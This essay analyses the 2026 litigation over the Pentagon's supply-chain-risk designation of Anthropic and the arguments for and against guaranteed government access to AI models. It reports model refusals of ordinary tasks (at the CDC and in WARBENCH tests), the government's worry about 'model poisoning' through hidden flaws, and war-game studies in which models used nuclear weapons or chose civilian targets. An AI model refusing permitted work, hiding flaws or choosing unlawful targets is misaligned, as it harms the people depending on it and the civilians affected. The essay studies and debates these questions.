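The judges in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case went on. This left Anthropic subject to that designation but free of the other. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness".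 At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described an AI model as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but that the statute's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

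The text gives Katsas some support. The word "maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not mean to require malice for the others. "Extract data" is also a fairly neutral phrase. According to a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, Katsas relied on the word "manipulate", which appears in both of the definition's lists of verbs and does not always imply bad intent.

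Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied a common rule of interpretation, by which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she argued, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. A contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions is neither. She also warned about the next vendor, which would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse gets the dissent backwards: it reports her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

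If Katsas is right, the definition covers much ordinary software. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for non-payment and could therefore "deny" the government its use. A developer that can send out updates would also qualify. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so most vendors will never face a designation. But the panel did not examine that finding very closely, so a vendor's protection now depends largely on the Secretary's restraint. The panel accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without checking each contractor's use of Claude, and it gave little weight to the stigma, noting reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

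The panel rejected the objection about notice just as briefly. The Department had claimed urgency and skipped the advance warning that section 4713 normally requires. On 19 March it sent Anthropic its supporting materials, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Katsas reasoned that any earlier error had done no harm because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. He also held that the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear Anthropic afterwards. But an official who has publicly announced a final decision is unlikely to be as open to persuasion in June as he might have been in February.

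The two courts do contradict each other on free speech. Lin, in the district court, found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's response. Katsas found no causal link, because the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Both drew on the Department's continued negotiations after Anthropic spoke out. Katsas took them as evidence that officials didn't mind the speech, while Lin concluded that officials would have accepted a quiet deal once they had made a public example of the company. The ultimatum supports Katsas's view because it concerned only the contract, but Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. Quite possibly, the Department wanted another vendor because Anthropic refused the term, and chose such a harsh way to get one because of the publicity.

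Many outsiders took Anthropic's side. The company counts 15 supporting and other amicus briefs (filings from people who are not parties to the case). They came from retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians, among others. The court's docket lists one brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In California, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared the same treatment without any findings or process.

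### Can Anthropic alter Claude on a classified network?

The government changed its position on this during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Its concern was now "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model before delivering it.

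The district court answered this fear by pointing out that the tests before approval use tasks like those the Department intends the model for, and that the Department decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, and it cited no evidence of tampering from its audit of the Claude models already in use. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model, which left only its claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

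Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority found a risk even if Anthropic can't reach a model after delivery. Katsas's reasoning therefore did not depend on a kill switch or a hidden flaw. Anthropic decides through training what each new version will do, and refusing updates would protect the Department only for a while, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

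This argument is sound, but it describes a fairly mild danger. If Anthropic trained a future Claude to decline certain military tasks, the refusals would show up in testing, and the Department could reject that version and buy from someone else. The two disputed limits were promises in a contract, not technical restrictions. Ordinary contracting powers would seem to be enough for a direct purchase. The case for a designation is stronger where Claude is part of a contractor's product, because the Department may not know it is there. However, Lin noted that the usual rules on excluded suppliers also cover many subcontractors.

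### The position in November 2026

As of late September, a permanent injunction from the California court still blocked the designation under section 3252, according to Mondaq. The designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. A contractor has to remove Claude only if a contracting officer directs it to in writing. The ban applies to whatever a company uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that includes something like a payroll program that runs on Claude. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop all Anthropic products to be safe.

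It is unclear how far the removal has gone. The 180 days would have run out at the beginning of September, but Mondaq gives 30 September as the Department's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Department cancelled its contracts with the company after the March notice, but in California the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Meanwhile, in April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, press reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

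No court has held that a vendor must supply a model on the government's terms. Anthropic brought both cases, and both concern how the government may exclude a supplier it no longer wants. Lin, who ruled against the government on nearly everything, still wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor. Anthropic could win every remaining appeal and have no right to sell Claude to the Pentagon with its two limits attached, while a government win may keep Anthropic out but would not give the government a right to use Claude without those limits.

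Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the panel's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. It also claims that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process. The parties had not settled by 18 November, when the government urged the court to deny the rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

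The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect almost any software supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Neither case is finished, and a rehearing petition is pending in Washington.

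## What are the arguments for guaranteed government access?

People who think a government should be able to count on a vendor's model usually argue that officials are accountable, that the agency relies on the vendor, that time is short in an emergency, that frontier models are scarce, or that the companies owe the state something in return for its help. Neither of Anthropic's lawsuits decides whether a government should have that assurance.

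Supporters of guaranteed access differ on what vendors should guarantee. Some want continued service, which would oblige a vendor to keep supplying what it already supplies, on the agreed terms, at least until the agency can switch to another system. Others want unlimited use, which would oblige the vendor to permit every lawful use, including those it has always prohibited. An agency can have either guarantee without the other. For example, a vendor might promise never to cut off its model during an emergency but still ban its use in autonomous weapons, or it might permit every lawful use but keep the right to end the contract on 30 days' notice.

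In June 2026 President Trump told the national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The aim, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". This is mainly a demand for continued service, although the same passage mentions the power to "prevent use of" a system, which might cover a usage policy. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do.

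### Accountability for the use of force

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argued from accountability when it supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about the use of military force should rest with people whom the public can hold to account.
2. Elected officials and the officers under them are accountable in this way, and a company's executives are not.
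3. A vendor that restricts the lawful military use of its AI system takes part in those decisions.
4. Therefore a vendor should not have the power to impose such restrictions.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies the first two premises. Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the Department. The third premise is much more doubtful, because ordinary suppliers also set terms of use, and we don't usually think they have taken over the customer's decisions. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer stopped distributors from selling several of its products for use in executions. Executions were lawful in many states, and the restriction made them harder to carry out, but the courts still decided who would be sentenced to death.

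Joel Thayer of AFPI accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Pfizer's drugs, by contrast, were not part of a system that soldiers were relying on during a war.

The argument from accountability is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If a company may refuse to do business with the government, it may presumably also offer a product with limits, which the government can turn down. Officials therefore have a good reason to reject a restricted model, but accountability does not entitle them to an unrestricted one. It is, however, a strong reason not to let a vendor approve individual operations, because an executive who decided whether a particular strike could go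 ahead would be exercising military judgement, even if the contract called it something else.

The officials' accountability is also in some doubt. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the President to the warfighter. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees that humans in that chain should answer for the use of AI. But he says this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that the present White House does. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law.

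None of this makes Amodei more accountable than the Secretary of War. If officials escape scrutiny, handing the decision to a company that voters cannot remove is a poor remedy, though a vendor's refusal may still block a bad decision that nobody else would have stopped. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that AFPI again supported the government in November, urging the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Such statements are a reason for public control of the technology, but also for caution about removing its developers' safeguards.

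### Reliance and the hold-up problem

Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, became worried about depending on Anthropic after the company asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid. He said on a podcast that he wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael took the worry to Secretary Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative. Before the Department and Anthropic split, an unnamed official had told Axios that the Department would need "an orderly replacement" before it could drop the company (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

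One argument is that an agency that has built a model into its operations cannot replace it quickly, and the vendor knows this. The vendor can therefore demand concessions up to the cost of switching, which is highest in an emergency. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gave a classic account of how, once one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other side can try to renegotiate. On this argument, the agency should obtain a binding promise of access before it becomes dependent.

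Suppose two vendors each offer an emergency agency a model for $10 million a year. The agency picks one and spends $6 million on adapting its software, testing and training. Switching to the other vendor would cost another $6 million and take four months, during which staff would do the work by hand at a cost of $2 million a month more than using the model. Switching would therefore cost 6 + (4 × 2) = $14 million. When the contract comes up for renewal, the vendor can ask for almost that much on top of the old price, because the agency would still lose less by paying than by switching.

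In a severe fire season, each month without the model might cost the agency $10 million instead of $2 million. Leaving would then cost 6 + (4 × 10) = $46 million, although the model has not improved and costs the vendor no more to run. The vendor could demand new restrictions instead of money, and the agency would accept any that did it less than $46 million of harm.

| The agency's protection | Most the vendor can extract in an ordinary year | Most it can extract in a severe fire season |
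|---|---|---|
| None | $14 million | $46 million |
| The vendor must keep serving on the old terms during the four months of a move | $6 million | $6 million |
| A second model, already tested and ready within a week | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The guarantee of continued service in the middle row removes all the extra leverage the vendor gained from the fire season, without permitting any new uses. An agency that also wants unlimited use needs a different argument for it.

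The table also shows why a guarantee may weaken the incentive to keep an alternative. Suppose a second model costs $3 million a year to keep ready. It would reduce the vendor's leverage in the fire season by $43.5 million without a guarantee, but by only $6 million with one, because the vendor would already have to keep serving during the changeover. A budget officer who doubted that the vendor would ever demand $6 million might then cut the second model. But the guarantee protects the agency only against the vendor's choices. If the vendor went bankrupt and its servers stopped, the agency would lose the full $46 million even with a guarantee. Guaranteed access is therefore worth more as an addition to a second supplier than as a replacement for one. Michael seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since he promised in May 2026 that the Department would never again be "single-threaded",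 according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

Judging by the public record, the hold-up problem does not describe the Anthropic case very well. A vendor that exploits a locked-in customer changes the terms after the customer has become dependent. Anthropic's two disputed restrictions were there from the start, and it was the Department that asked for new terms. The theory could even apply in the other direction, since Anthropic had obtained a security clearance and built special models for a customer that then threatened to shut it out unless it gave way.

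Thayer's version of the reliance argument avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require the vendor to behave badly. He argues that the ability to withhold, alter or condition access is enough to create an operational risk. This is true, and a careful agency would plan for it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar fear about future versions of Claude. But the risk Michael described on the podcast was mostly that of outages and refusals, and a promise from the vendor would not have kept the software running or retrained the model.

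### What happened with Starlink in Ukraine?

Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, after the Russian invasion of 2022. Many people believe that Musk switched the service off near Crimea that year to stop a drone attack on the Russian fleet. If that were true, it would be an ideal example of a vendor withdrawing in a crisis.

Walter Isaacson told the story this way in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), and corrected it around the time the book came out. In the corrected version, Starlink had not been working near Crimea. The Ukrainians thought it was, and when they discovered the mistake they asked Musk to enable it for the attack. He refused because he feared the attack would lead to a much larger war.

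The corrected episode still gives some support to the argument from accountability, because Musk, a private citizen, made a decision with serious military consequences based on his own estimate of how Russia would respond. However, a guarantee of continued service would not have helped the Ukrainians, because Musk did not cut off working service. They would have needed a guarantee that covered new places and uses. SpaceX also had no Pentagon contract for the service in Ukraine at the time; the Pentagon announced one in June 2023. Musk later said he would have enabled the service if the President had directed him to. If so, an accountable official could have made the decision, but nobody involved one.

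A different incident would be a better precedent for withdrawing service. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage over parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, troops suddenly lost a working service in battle, which is what a guarantee of continued service is meant to prevent.

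Whether the comparison with AI holds depends on where the model runs. SpaceX operates its network day to day and can disable it in one region. A vendor that serves a model from its own computers has much the same power, but Anthropic has no such power over the copies of Claude on the Department's classified networks.

### When there is no time to ask

Some emergencies leave no time to negotiate an exception. If a vendor's rule prohibits a use the agency needs and only the vendor can waive it, the agency has to act without the model or break the rule. Proponents therefore argue that the vendor must permit every lawful use in advance.

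HSToday's *The Real Stakes in the DOW vs. Anthropic AI Battle* illustrates this with a missile attack in which detection, analysis and response take seconds. The column concedes that nobody really expects an officer to call the vendor then. The worry is that a usage policy or a refusal built into the system would already have limited what the model does. SecurityWeek quotes Michael speaking more bluntly about autonomous weapons: "I need someone who’s not going to wig out in the middle."

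Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, adds that the problem grows with the number of vendors. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he describes a planner who must check an operation against five companies' different limits. This is a real drawback of buying from several suppliers, and a common set of terms would reduce it.

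Still, I doubt that the argument justifies unlimited use, because the lack of time is a reason to settle the rules beforehand, whatever they are. A clear prohibition takes no time to apply during the attack, since the commander has known about it for months and has planned to use something else. Vague rules cause delay, as do rules that allow exceptions case by case. On this point, Anthropic's reported willingness to consider exceptions in real time was worse than a flat refusal, because it left open a question that someone might have to settle during an operation. The parties could instead list the exceptions in the contract, name the official who may invoke them, and let the vendor object afterwards.

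Permission given in advance also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them. An agency that may need an answer within seconds has to find such refusals in testing, because a contract term won't prevent them in a crisis.

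Governments already arrange emergency access to another privately run service, the telephone network. In a disaster, so many people call at once that the lines fill up. The United States therefore enrols officials, hospitals and emergency workers in priority schemes in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate access during the disaster. With the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service and the Wireless Priority Service, an enrolled user dials a code and the network moves the call ahead of others. A third scheme, Telecommunications Service Priority, requires companies to repair enrolled lines first.

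A similar arrangement would be useful for AI. A vendor short of computing capacity could serve enrolled emergency agencies first. An agency would have to enrol particular services and test the arrangement, but this seems a modest thing to ask of a large vendor. It would address capacity shortages, which are much more likely during a flood than a vendor's moral objection.

A supporter of unlimited use might argue that an AI vendor should have no more say over how the military uses its model than a telephone company has over what a general says on the phone. But a telephone only carries the general's words, whereas a language model writes the analysis or picks out the target, and a vendor may reasonably worry about whether its product can do that reliably. The telephone schemes are a good model for priority and repair, but a weak precedent for overriding a vendor's judgement about what its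 product is fit to do.

An ordinary commercial term can disrupt an agency's emergency work even when the agency has no objection to the vendor's rules on use. In summer 2018, Verizon slowed the data connection of a Santa Clara County fire vehicle that was helping to coordinate the response to a huge wildfire in California, because the department had used up its monthly data allowance. According to the county's fire chief, Verizon's staff told the department to move to a plan that cost more than twice as much before they would restore the speed. Verizon later called this a customer support mistake, since its practice was to lift such limits in emergencies. The firefighters needed someone at the company with the authority and instructions to restore the connection immediately.

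### Scarcity

One argument is that the government needs a right to use existing models because it cannot build an equivalent itself and may not be able to switch vendors. An agency that dislikes one vendor's terms can normally buy from another, but this doesn't help if only a few companies can make a model good enough for the task, if they all impose the same restriction, or if the company that refuses has a much better model than the others. Nguyen describes the United States as a customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

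The government's own conduct is evidence both for and against the claim that suitable vendors are scarce. Hegseth told Amodei in February 2026 that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from", which is hard to reconcile with scarcity. By May he had eight suppliers, and Defense One quotes Rand Waldron of Oracle as saying that officials wanted "to replace Anthropic with four model providers". Yet in April, weeks after the President ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Management and Budget was reportedly preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. An administration with an equally good substitute would have had little reason to make this exception.

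Scarcity seems to be real for particular tasks, though perhaps only until other developers catch up. A vendor can't withdraw an open-weight model, so Grogan thinks such models remove the problem. But his claim that open models had reached the frontier dates from March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. He also says that most of the leading open reasoning models came from China, and a US defence agency may not want to build its operations on those.

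A guarantee might also make scarcity worse. Companies can decline government business, and more capable companies need it less. HSToday predicts that some frontier developers will limit their participation or be selective about it. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits if it deprives itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

So far, suppliers have not left in large numbers. Michael said that the eight suppliers, which include several of Anthropic's strongest competitors, had promised to let the Department use their tools "for all lawful use cases". This is decent evidence that a broad term does not drive everyone away. We can't infer from it how these companies would respond to a strict guarantee, because OpenAI, for one, says that its contract contains the same safeguards that Anthropic wanted. Such terms may also cause problems inside the companies.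 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 because she thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received.

Because so few companies make frontier models, a guarantee of access is attractive to the government but risky to insist on. If sixty companies made them, the government could lose one over a contract term with little effect. With five or six, losing one may mean losing the best model for some important task. A promise of continued service is less likely to drive away a reluctant vendor, because the vendor can keep its limits on how the model is used.

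### What do the companies owe in return?

The remaining argument is about fairness. Leigh Ann O'Neill, AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, says Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". The institute argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) that companies should not enjoy the status of national infrastructure while disclaiming the responsibilities that come with it.

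The argument assumes that the state gives AI companies valuable benefits, that whoever accepts such benefits owes something in return, and that access in a crisis is an appropriate return. The benefits are substantial and include contracts, support for the data centres and energy the companies need, and export controls that keep the most advanced chips from Chinese competitors. Trump's June memorandum also offers companies intelligence about threats, help with vetting their staff and protection for their data centres. It promises help against malicious distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers to copy its abilities.

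But most of these benefits may not create a debt. A government contract pays a vendor for a service, and the vendor owes nothing more once it has delivered that service. Anthropic's defence agreement was also worth only a small fraction of the money it raised from investors. Export controls serve the state's strategic aims, and companies benefit from them whether or not they asked for them. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that giving people benefits does not by itself entitle the giver to demand payment. His objection is weaker where a company has lobbied or applied for the benefit, as some AI companies have.

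The companies also give something back. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and according to the district court it committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. The idea of reciprocity doesn't establish how much is enough. A company that owes the country something could meet that obligation by offering priority service during a disaster, a discount, or help in moving to a competitor, none of which requires it to give up its limits on use.

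The state could avoid this problem by stating its conditions beforehand. It could offer scarce grid connections or protection against foreign spies to companies that promise to keep serving emergency agencies for, say, six months after any dispute. A company could then decide whether the benefit was worth the obligation. The June memorandum offers its security partnerships to "willing" companies but does not mention access as a condition.

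## What are the arguments for letting vendors refuse or withdraw?

People who want vendors to keep some control over their models give five main reasons. The developer may know that a model is unfit for a task. The law may permit uses that most people would consider abuses. The officials who want to use a model for something are also the first to judge whether that use is legal. A vendor's refusal can slow an unlawful order. Companies are also normally free to choose what they sell and to explain their choice in public.

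These reasons appeal to people who seldom agree with each other, including civil-liberties lawyers, free-market groups and some employees of Anthropic's competitors. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A vendor might want only a limit that the agency knows about before signing, or it might want the right to withdraw a model already in use, perhaps during an operation. Withdrawing a model during an operation can do much more harm, so it needs a stronger case.

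### Is the model fit for the task?

The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* points out that Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is a practical one about reliability. A developer trains the model, tests it before release and hears from many customers when it fails, so the developer may know about weaknesses that a new buyer has not found.

Experiments since 2025 give some support to the claim that models are unreliable in military decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of them ever made a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no deadline,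 but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. (Payne also gives a figure of 95%, which is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, not the share in which they used the weapons.)

However, these models were playing to win, and random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more violent one. Models that give advice seem less warlike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. No model recommended a strike more than 1.9% of the time.

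More worryingly for an agency, the advice often changed. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options differed between runs. Some of this disagreement is between neighbouring options, such as threatening conventional force and using it, and Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. But an officer who asks once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

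Other studies have tested whether models follow the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts with three older models. All three chose civilian targets, and Llama 3.1 did so almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations that tested compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Small models that can run on a laptop complied in less than 40%, and one of them fell from 31% to 7.5% after it was compressed to save memory. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the three AI judges that scored the answers, using checklists by military lawyers, were also among the models tested.

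Models do well on simpler questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 mostly older or smaller models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and refusals were rare. But choosing the right rule from three options is much easier than noticing that a rule applies while planning a battle. Li and colleagues found that most violations came from models that had missed the legal problem altogether.

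These studies mostly concern plans and recommendations, which Anthropic's policy allows, and none tests an autonomous weapon. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026), four human rights and technology groups made a related criticism in a brief that supported neither side. They argued that Anthropic's red line does not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems. If unreliability justifies a limit, Anthropic may have set its own in the wrong place.

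The best reply to the argument from reliability is that a developer who knows about a defect has a duty to warn the Department, but not necessarily a right to forbid the model's use. The Department can test the model on its own tasks, and it knows more than any vendor about the alternatives and the consequences of going without the model. All the experiments above came from outside the companies whose models they tested, so developers aren't the only ones with this knowledge. Refusals by a vendor's model aren't always a good guide to danger either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude but broke the law more often when it did answer. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union.

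A warning does little good if the buyer can ignore it and other people bear the consequences. A vendor that thinks its model will kill the wrong people in a particular use has a good reason not to sell it for that use, even if the customer accepts the risk.

### What does the law allow agencies to do with bought data?

Suppose a defence agency wants to know which phones were near a protest and where their owners went afterwards. It could try to get the records from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police needed a warrant to demand seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. But the agency could also buy similar data from a broker, which collects information from apps, websites and public records and sells it.

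The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology explained the law on such purchases to the D.C. Circuit in March 2026, in a brief attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for some kinds of data, but only when it demands the data from communications and computing companies, and the Act does not cover brokers. The Department maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on intelligence surveillance, doesn't cover purchases either.

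That leaves the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect some records that people share with a company, such as bank records and the numbers they dial. *Carpenter* limited this rule, but the Defense Intelligence Agency calls it a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough. When the groups filed their brief, no court had settled whether the amendment restricts such purchases, and the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about location records that police obtained from Google.

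The Department's own rules add few limits. A 2016 manual lets its intelligence staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything the public can buy, if they reasonably believe they need it for their work. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.

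Language models reduce the work needed to analyse such data. A purchased file may contain the movements of thousands of phones without any names. One phone might be at a particular house every night, at a school on weekdays and at a mosque on Fridays. An analyst could work out who owns it, but wouldn't have time to do this for everybody in the file. AI tools can do this at scale and combine the results with web browsing and social media posts, but they can also make mistakes on the same scale. The ACLU points out that US police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition, a different kind of AI, misidentified them.

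This is why Anthropic and the civil-liberties groups do not think an any-lawful-use term protects Americans from mass surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon replies that law and policy already prohibit such surveillance. In June 2026 the White House also promised never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people", MeriTalk reports. But these assurances don't cover purchases that the government considers lawful. Just Security argues that they rest on the assumption that bought data falls outside the definition of mass surveillance.

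The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI also replaced a Biden-era one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the earlier policy came with a list of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards, and that the new one has no equivalent. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, views the new memorandum more favourably, citing several restraints, including protections against undetected flaws in models. The two assessments are compatible, because requiring a model to work properly doesn't determine whom an agency may use it to watch.

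A defender of the Department can reply that Congress, not a company, should close the gap. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. A vendor that imposes the same rule by contract doesn't have to persuade the Senate. The rule also binds only that vendor's customers, so an agency can run the same analysis on another company's model. And the vendor may make odd choices about what to prohibit. The ACLU cites a New York Times report that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

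These are good reasons to want a law, but weaker reasons for a vendor to sell its model for the practice while no law exists. A company is not obliged to help with something just because Congress has not banned it.

### Who decides what is lawful?

Even a good law would leave a problem with the any-lawful-use term, because in practice the agency's own lawyers or the Justice Department's decide first what the law permits, often in secret. The ACLU cites the warrantless wiretapping that began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the CIA's torture programme. Government lawyers approved both in secret opinions that found little support once they became public.

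A third example began after 2001, when Congress let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government interpreted "relevant" to cover the records of nearly every phone call in the United States, arguing that some of them might become useful later. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme. If a vendor had supplied a model to analyse those records under an any-lawful-use term, its lawyers couldn't have objected to the interpretation because they wouldn't have known about it.

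Individuals have trouble challenging such surveillance programmes in court. They usually can't prove that the government watched them, and even if they can, the government may argue that the case would reveal state secrets.

There is some check on the executive's interpretation of the law, however. Judges of the secret surveillance court approved the phone records programme many times, and congressional committees and inspectors general can also examine classified work. A company's lawyers know less about the facts than any of these people, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. It would be strange to give the lawyers' reading of a surveillance statute more weight than a judge's.

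A vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by prohibiting an activity in plain words, for example "do not use the model to identify the owners of phones in bulk location data from the United States". An analyst can follow that rule without a legal opinion. But the vendor can enforce it only as far as it knows how the model is used. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts on classified networks, so the Department would interpret Anthropic's limits too, at least until somebody complained.

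### Can a supplier's refusal check an abuse of power?

One argument is that a government usually needs many people's help to do something terrible, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. AI can reduce the number needed. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months might take a model a few moments, leaving fewer people who could alert the press. Amodei warned in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it. With fewer people involved, the vendor may be one of the last parties able to refuse.

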